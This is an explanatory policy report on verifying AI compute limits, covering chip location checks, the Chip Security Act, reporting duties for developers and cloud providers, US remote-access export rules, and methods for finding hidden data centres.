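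Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, is closer to what the researchers propose. Customers install it to monitor the condition of their chips, and it can estimate the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software. By November 2026, the company was requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. At the end of that month, Nvidia said it would require the tool of all its customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

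A supplier can obtain location data without a law or a treaty if its customers want to keep buying from it. For example, a cloud company that wants next year's chips has a reason to let Nvidia see where this year's are. Nvidia has no such leverage over a smuggler's front company that plans to disappear after one purchase.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0. The vote was in March 2026.

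The bill became more flexible as it moved through the House. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The March 2026 text calls for one that can reliably verify whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this version at length. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site would count. Pings are another option, and *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists attestations by companies. The Commerce Department would decide which to require.

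The deadlines also became longer:

| Requirement | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
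| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and any stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the delays and to the word "periodic". An owner who knows the date of an audit can move incriminating chips beforehand, so audits need to be random or at very short notice.

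Another optional provision would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would amount to a national chip registry. This provision matters more for a future monitoring regime, and Rehman wants it to be compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty.

The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had made minimal changes but had not yet released the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

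Eastland describes the requirement as a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion. Accepting inventory monitoring as an alternative could weaken the law considerably, because the CSET researchers found inventory tools not secure enough. The effect would depend largely on the rule Commerce writes. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend letting companies choose any method at first, provided it meets all four of their criteria.

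### Objections to mandatory checks

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it had joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before legislating. Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but acknowledged that they never put it in writing. According to Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

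Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence, because a company that requires its customers to use location software evidently believes the software works, at least on its newer chips. That doesn't show whether the software can withstand a determined smuggler, or whether other chipmakers could introduce something similar within a year. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, puts the time in which governments could introduce a first set of methods at about a year, which fits the revised deadline better than the original 180 days.

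China's government has raised concerns about surveillance. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security issues with the H20 chip. The regulator's statement, quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches.

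A server can time a chip's reply to learn the chip's identity and distance without seeing the data it is processing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The paper claims that the bill therefore forbids such mechanisms, but the clause only means that the bill does not require them, so a company could still add one.

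Foster's other plans may also make foreign buyers nervous. In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed time-limited licences for chips, and he intends to introduce a bill requiring a valid licence before an advanced chip can connect. This would address the problem of chips that don't respond to location checks, since a chip that avoided the checks would eventually become useless to its owner. It would also give the United States something very like the remote control that Beijing complained about.

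Many recent AI chips have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to protect data even from the computer's own operating system. CSET's proposal would use the keys in this area to sign the chip's replies to location checks. The R Street Institute argues that opening a network path to this area would create a weakness in the part of the chip that is supposed to be safest. Hackers could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or interfere with the timing.

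Independent testers should check whether the feature puts the chip's security at risk before anyone makes it compulsory. TRT World reports that security specialists think a safe design is possible, but a particular update could still be poorly made. Attacks on timing are less alarming. An attacker who slows down the replies can make honest owners look suspicious, but cannot make a distant chip seem near as long as the system uses the delay only to set a maximum distance. A system that guesses a chip's position from typical delays would be easier to mislead.

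Mandatory checks could drive customers away from American chips. Transformer describes a possible outcome in which foreign governments come to distrust chips with tracking and Huawei gains business. CSIS also asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. The bill's supporters expect the opposite. A draft published by the House Rules Committee predicted that secure chips would let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork, and IAPS argues that checks on individual chips could reduce the need for bans on whole countries.

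Both predictions are plausible, and they concern different buyers. A cloud company in Malaysia might gladly accept a ping in return for a quicker licence. A government that already suspects Washington of spying would probably be less interested. Huawei's chips are now well behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity, which limits how many customers can switch to them. More will be able to switch if Huawei's production grows.

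### What a non-participant could avoid

Buyers outside a monitoring regime have the least reason to cooperate with location checks. In 2025, CNAS recommended location software so that owners could prove their chips are not in China. This proof helps an owner who wants to keep buying chips, but a state that has rejected monitoring has no need for it. The seller must therefore build in the feature before the sale, while it still controls the chip. Chips that a state made for itself would not have the feature, and older imports would get it only if their owners installed an update.

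Even a new chip with the feature needs a connection to a landmark server. A non-participating government could block the messages at its border, and the seller would learn only that a group of chips had stopped responding. If the government let the messages through but refused to host any servers, the location estimates would be imprecise. Beijing is about 950 km from Seoul, and a signal through a perfectly straight fibre cable would take around 9.5 milliseconds to go there and back. That delay would show only that the chip was within about 1,400 km of a server in Seoul, which is not precise enough to identify a data centre. The area includes much of eastern China, both Koreas and a large part of Japan.

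The checks are more useful in the countries that chips pass through on their way to a non-participant. Grunewald says smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and send them on. If buyers in that country must have their chips answer pings from a local server, chips that leave will stop replying quickly. The seller can then ask the buyer for an explanation and withhold the next order. This requires the seller's agreement but not the non-participant's, and a follow-up visit needs the help of the third country's government.

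A ping also cannot show who is using a chip or what for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that would pass the same location check whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, which suggests that this gap is large. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders cleared for the same defence package, includes provisions against such remote access, and a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 had already taken a first step towards blocking it. Enforcing those rules depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

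## Can reporting laws reach developers that do not volunteer?

A government can legally require either the developer or the company that rents it chips to report who is using the chips and for how much training. But the government needs some power over one of them, which it might have if the developer is based in its territory, sells models there, or rents from a company that operates there.

### The White House Accord

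Some developers have agreed to outside checks without a law requiring them. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor would assess the same controls, and a committee of the company's board would oversee everyone involved. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method.

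None of these commitments involves declaring chips or reporting the size of a training run. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, even for the companies that signed. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes "every company" responsible for developing its technology safely, but this is a statement of principle and puts no duty on companies that did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of AI chips, are not among the six signatories, so only ordinary law binds them if they train a large model.

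### Laws that apply to everyone above a threshold

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so notice can be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties that follow, but it must still notify the Commission. If it doesn't, and the Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can designate the model as subject to those duties. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

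The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers must notify the Commission whether or not its government has agreed to anything. A developer that trains an equally large model solely for a government outside the EU has no such duty.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027,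 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

In California and New York, compute determines which developers the law covers, but each developer works out for itself whether it has crossed the threshold and does not have to tell the state how many operations a training run took. In the EU, the Commission receives a notification, but this is also based on the developer's own figure. A developer that miscounts or lies would be hard to catch from its filings alone, because the regulator has no other figures to compare them with.

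### What a compute provider knows

The company that rents out the chips has that second set of figures. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use compute providers much as they already use banks and airlines, which have to identify their customers, keep records and sometimes refuse service. A developer that declines to sign an accord would still have to open an account and pay the provider to rent 10,000 chips.

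The United States came close to requiring such reports. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for developers and directed compute providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the requirement for compute providers. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the rule would have required American providers to report the training run and the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

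These checks are known as know-your-customer rules. A provider already holds most of the information, but a customer determined to hide can give a false name or use a front company. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns a company. This would be too expensive to do for every cloud customer, but it is more realistic for the few that rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

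The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found when they examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers.

| Data | Does the provider already collect it? | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips rented, hours used | Yes | The most operations the customer could have run | Hardly at all |
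| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | The likely type of job | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some providers do | The type of job and the operations actually run | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code and training data | No | Which model or data the customer used | The provider normally cannot look |

### Estimating operations from a bill

A provider can estimate a customer's operations from the number of chips it rented and for how long:

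operations = chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days. The bill is for 14.4 million chip-hours, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the estimate is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

That is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. The provider does not know the true utilisation, but it can calculate how much its estimate depends on it. The customer would have to keep utilisation below about 19 per cent to stay under the EU's 10^25, which would waste most of an expensive rental. At 16-bit precision, even 100 per cent utilisation would give a total of only 5.2 × 10^25, below California's 10^26. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which raises the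 theoretical maximum to just over 10^26, though no real training run would achieve it.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues say that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. By the formula, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. A regulator who used 60,000 chips as the trigger for reports would miss some runs above the threshold.

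A customer's bill, like a figure for a site's energy use, gives only a total and does not distinguish one large run from many small jobs. Providers can estimate utilisation more accurately by reading counters on the chips or measuring power, but this does not establish what the operations were for.

### Training a model or serving it

A provider can often guess what a customer is doing without reading its data. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Serving a model to the public involves constant internet traffic from users' requests and the model's answers. Demand also varies with the time of day.

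Published evidence that software can tell such jobs apart is encouraging but indirect. Researchers trained a classifier on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT, and it identified which of ten model architectures a job used with 95 per cent accuracy. Other studies of high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, some using only power draw. But recognising an architecture is a different task from distinguishing training from serving. Heim and colleagues also say the results may not carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier.

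An accuracy of 95 per cent may also be too low for a legal duty to report. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs above the threshold, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of each group. It would flag 19 of the 20 but also 49 of the other 980, so more than two-thirds of its reports would be mistaken. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations with the classifier, and following up when the two disagree or the classifier's result is uncertain.

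Changes in how developers train models probably make detection harder. Heim and colleagues judged detection likely to be feasible for large pre-training runs, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and for large-scale serving. But developers often follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and then learns from the results. Producing those answers looks a lot like serving. A provider could still report the total operations, so a regulator would at least know which customers to ask.

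### Privacy and trade secrets

Whether the US Constitution would allow compulsory reporting of this kind depends mainly on what the provider has to report, according to Lu's article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Lu thinks a government can probably require objective figures, such as processing power used and the length of a training run. Requiring access to what customers store or compute would be much harder to defend.

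The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of this protection for information they give to a company. The doctrine may well cover records of compute use. Lu argues that it does not cover encrypted content, because a customer who encrypts data and keeps the key has taken active steps to keep the provider from reading it. A provider that searches customers' data only because the government requires it may also count as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to its search.

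Lu's second argument is based on the First Amendment. If computer code is a form of expression, forcing a company to write a decryption tool compels it to speak. Requiring a company to make subjective judgements may raise the same problem. The 2024 draft rule covered models whose capabilities could aid malicious cyber activity, but did not say how to identify them. A cloud provider cannot identify them from a customer's bill, so it might have had to examine a model's inputs or training data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have deliberately made such inspection difficult. They let customers hold their own encryption keys, and Amazon and Microsoft offer confidential computing, which prevents even the cloud operator from reading data while the chips process it.

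These are a legal scholar's arguments, not court rulings. They matter much less for a compute threshold than for a rule about capabilities, because a provider can estimate the number of operations without seeing any content.

Even figures about compute use can reveal trade secrets. A rival might infer from the size and timing of a training run that a new model is coming, and traffic between chips could reveal how a developer splits training across them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data. Developers have more reason to worry when they rent compute from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which also build AI models.

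Lu recommends narrow rules that limit reports to objective measurements. Heim and colleagues would apply them only to customers with access to frontier-scale clusters, and would have providers state in their terms of service what they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. Clear terms would also help legally, because Lu finds that a customer's consent to monitoring depends on how specific the terms are. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing will let customers prove a single more detailed fact, such as which data they trained on, without revealing the rest. Providers cannot yet offer this for most facts a regulator might want.

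### Where reports from providers fall short

Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no outside compute provider can report on them. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own compute provider, so that it could not avoid reporting by calling its use internal. This closes the gap in the law, but the regulator would again rely on the developer's own figures. A chip registry would at least show how many chips the company had bought.

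A developer that rents can also split a training run among several providers. If the customer with 10,000 H100s spends 20 days at each of three companies, each company sees about 7 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold of 10^25. Heim and colleagues compare this to breaking up a bank deposit to avoid a report. They propose that providers report a customer's rate of computing as well as the total. Each of the three companies could then see that the customer had enough chips to pass the threshold in about 29 days, even though it left after 20. Using chips at several providers at the same time would be harder to spot from the rate, but the parts of the run would have to exchange data, and providers meter traffic in and out of their clusters. In either case, someone has to collect the reports and recognise that the accounts belong to one developer, which again depends on good identity checks.

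Reporting laws do not apply to a provider in a non-participating state. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in a few countries could drive AI development to countries with looser ones, and they consider wide international adoption essential. The United States has recently tried to reach such providers through the American chips they use.

### American rules on remote access

Since October 2023, US rules have barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country if the chips are for a company headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not expressly cover renting, so Chinese companies apparently could legally use the chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access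 to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold, but about 39 days to reach the 10^24 limit in the draft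 treaty by Scher and colleagues.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, which needs its authorisation even if the chips never move. Operators are liable even if they took no part in importing the chips, and American-owned data centres are not exempt. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators that already supply significant compute to the restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau exempts systems that only recommend products or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

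The rule effectively creates a know-your-customer duty that suppliers pass on to their customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects exporters to obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre refuses, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company. A data centre may therefore need to ask about its customers' customers.

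It is unclear whether the Bureau has the authority to do all this. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, but it now maintains that its 2023 rule covered renting all along. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it when the rule came out, and the remote-access provisions in the defence bill were also pending. A company that loses business because of the new rule would have plausible grounds to challenge it in court.

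Suppliers had begun to act before the rule. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia would not sell to customers renting more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This policy resembles an older US test, under which a data centre's chips may count as exported for a Chinese company that uses more than half of the centre's compute. The new rule is far stricter for large operators. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Chinese companies could rent almost 50,000 under Nvidia's policy, but only about 750 without a licence under the rule.

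The Megaspeed case shows how slowly such checks can work and how much they depend on the host country. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not request records from Nvidia until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. American agents worked with local law enforcement to conduct on-site checks in Singapore. Host governments can also impose their own duties. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

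A data centre in China that runs on Huawei's chips, however, has no American supplier asking for its customer list.

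## Can hidden data centres be found from outside?

Other states can learn about a data centre that runs on a non-participant's own chips only by observing the building. Some of these buildings will be easy to find, because a non-participant has promised nothing and may build in the open. An undeclared facility, which holds enough AI chips to fall under the rules but which nobody has reported to the regime, is harder to find. Its owner may be hiding it, or it may look like thousands of other industrial buildings.

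Large data centres are hard to disguise because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW), so it needs machinery that can remove 10 MW of heat at any hour. Most remote detection relies on spotting this machinery or the power supply.

### What satellites and aircraft show

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, describes what an analyst looks for in daylight images. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site and often has a flat, pale roof. Backup generators stand beside it in regular rows, and a substation may be visible nearby. Cooling towers appear as clusters of round fans, each several feet across. A warehouse can have an equally large roof, but it has trucks and loading areas around its edges. An analyst can identify most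 of these features in commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimetres.

FAS gives prices for images ranging from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing a country the size of Spain (about half a million square kilometres) once would cost around $7.5 million. Most governments could afford that, but they would still need people or software to examine the images.

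Construction is the best time to look for a hidden data centre, because a series of satellite images shows the land being cleared, the halls being built and the cooling equipment arriving. FAS compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with the companies' announcements, and found that official timelines and permits did not always match the activity on the ground. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) expect satellites to be more useful during construction and maintenance than during operation even for data centres on the seabed, which they consider an unlikely way to evade an agreement.

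Infrared images can show whether a finished site is running. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling never stop. The London company SatVu published a thermal image of a large cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, that showed which chillers and transformers were working, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The satellite's camera had already failed when SatVu released the image, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. An AI cluster and a cryptocurrency mine of the same size give off the same amount of heat, so the amount of heat does not show which of the two a site is.

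Researchers can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's estimates of this kind can be wrong by a factor of two, so a site estimated at 100 MW might use 50 MW or 200 MW. According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that satellites reveal little about the number or type of chips inside. FAS accepts that no daylight image can show the chips, but considers the images good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

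The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. Ambiguous images are less of a problem for the IAEA because it can send inspectors. A non-participant in an AI monitoring regime can turn inspectors away, so other states may have to rely on the images and whatever other evidence they can collect.

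Aircraft and drones can photograph the sides of buildings as well as the roofs, at centimetre resolution. But they need access to the airspace, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the states most able to hide a large facility can also refuse overflights. Aerial surveys are more practical where a developer from a non-participating state has put its chips in a country that cooperates.

### Electricity, purchases and people

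A data centre draws roughly the same power at night as during the day, whereas the demand of most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility company could search its records for this flat pattern, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. An investigator who finds a steady 10 MW load would therefore need other evidence to show that it is an AI data centre.

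A non-participant's utilities are unlikely to hand over their electricity records, so other states would have to get them through intelligence gathering. The records also omit power generated on-site, which is a legitimate and possibly growing practice.

Building permits and company documents are useful for finding data centres in countries that publish them. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding hundreds of American projects even though developers often operate through obscure holding companies. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC. Ordinary commercial secrecy can look much like treaty evasion, so a project with an unknown owner is only weak evidence of a secret AI programme.

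Equipment suppliers may know more about hidden data centres than the permit office does. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' private documents could reveal hidden sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) had earlier proposed monitoring purchases of this equipment. If a company that claims to run a warehouse orders 50 MW of cooling equipment, investigators have good reason to check its address. They would need cooperation from the supplier or its government, but not from the buyer. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining such records in one system, by analogy with banks' anti-money-laundering checks. A state that makes its own cooling and electrical equipment could keep most of these purchases out of foreign records.

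Construction workers, technicians and researchers might also report a site. They can do so without their government's permission, but they need a safe way to contact someone abroad and some confidence that they will be protected. Small sites employ fewer people, so fewer could report them.

Intelligence services can try to intercept communications, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the cluster. The external connection carries much less traffic, mainly data and software downloads and saved copies of the model. Services can also place instruments near a suspected site to measure vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions. Governments already use several such methods to detect underground construction. Because the sensors have to be close to the site, they are suitable for confirming a suspicion but not for searching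 a country.

### How small a site can be found?

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*, which the Existential Risk Observatory published in July 2026, asks how well these methods work as sites get smaller. Its premise is that a regime must control every group of chips large enough to break the agreement. The authors divide that task into three problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** making sure that chips in monitored facilities do not break the rules.
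- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** making sure that new chips go into monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that are outside monitored facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the regime to keep working for monitored chips and new chips even if the compute threshold falls. Inspectors can check monitored chips individually and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole facility. New chips come from a small number of factories, which can stop production if nobody can track the output. There is no such fallback for hidden capacity, which becomes harder to find as the threshold falls because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more of them to rule out.

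The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, is a typical case. It treats unknown data centres as out of scope but calls them a very important upstream problem.

Tracking new chips would limit the search to older ones, but this would not help with a non-participant with its own chip factories. Untracked new chips would keep arriving at its sites, so other states would have to keep searching.

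Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates depend mainly on cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled equipment, often with cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A row of tall towers beside a fairly small building is therefore unusual, but it is not conclusive evidence of a data centre, since 3 per cent of a million such buildings would be 30,000.

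A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of each method for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Method | Cooperation it needs | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
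|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Utility companies | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, are still mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below this size. One reason is the number of candidates. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and another of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An investigator could plausibly examine every data centre above 10 MW. Examining all those above 0.1 MW would take far longer, and that estimate excludes the millions of other businesses that use a similar amount of power.

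Koopmanschap and Barten rate all three physical methods as only partly effective against a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and as ineffective against one of 10,000. They think the larger site would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Informants and documents might still expose a hidden site.

Combining methods improves the odds of finding a hidden data centre. If satellites miss 40 per cent of hidden sites and informants miss 50 per cent, both together would miss 20 per cent, provided their failures are unrelated. The combined miss rate would probably be higher, because an owner careful enough to hide a site from satellites is probably also careful about staff, so the two methods would tend to miss the same sites.

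### The evidence behind the 10 MW figure

The claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW comes from one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's 2025 *Data Center Classifier*. The classifier is a program that sorts satellite images by whether they contain a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

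Four small sites are not much evidence. A classifier that misses all four could still detect as many as 53 per cent of similar sites, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The largest missed site had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample contains no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The results would therefore look the same whether detection starts to fail at 4 MW or at 9 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also difficult to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites behind it. The classifier's true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent if it found 10 out of 10 sites, but would be at least 97 per cent if it found 100 out of 100. Any such test also relies on sites already known to be data centres, so it cannot include a successfully hidden one.

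Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, and a national search would depend heavily on this rate. Suppose a country has 100 data centres above 10 MW and a million other large buildings. A classifier that found all 100 and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others would produce 1,100 suspects, of which only one in eleven would be a data centre. Many of the 100 would not be used for AI. Analysts could eliminate most false alarms by looking more closely, but they should not treat a flag as confirmation, especially if other states might respond with sanctions.

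Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. They think one study is enough to show that detection is possible at this scale, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites. Their view seems right for sites that nobody is hiding. The figure is best understood as a rough indication of what outsiders can do with public images, and basing a treaty on it would be risky.

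### From the size of a site to the size of a training run

Most proposed agreements limit the number of operations in a training run rather than the size of a building. The two are easy to connect if the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

operations = H100-equivalents × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ H100-equivalents × 10^21

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 10^24 operations in a month, one with 10,000 about 10^25, and one with 100,000 about 10^26.

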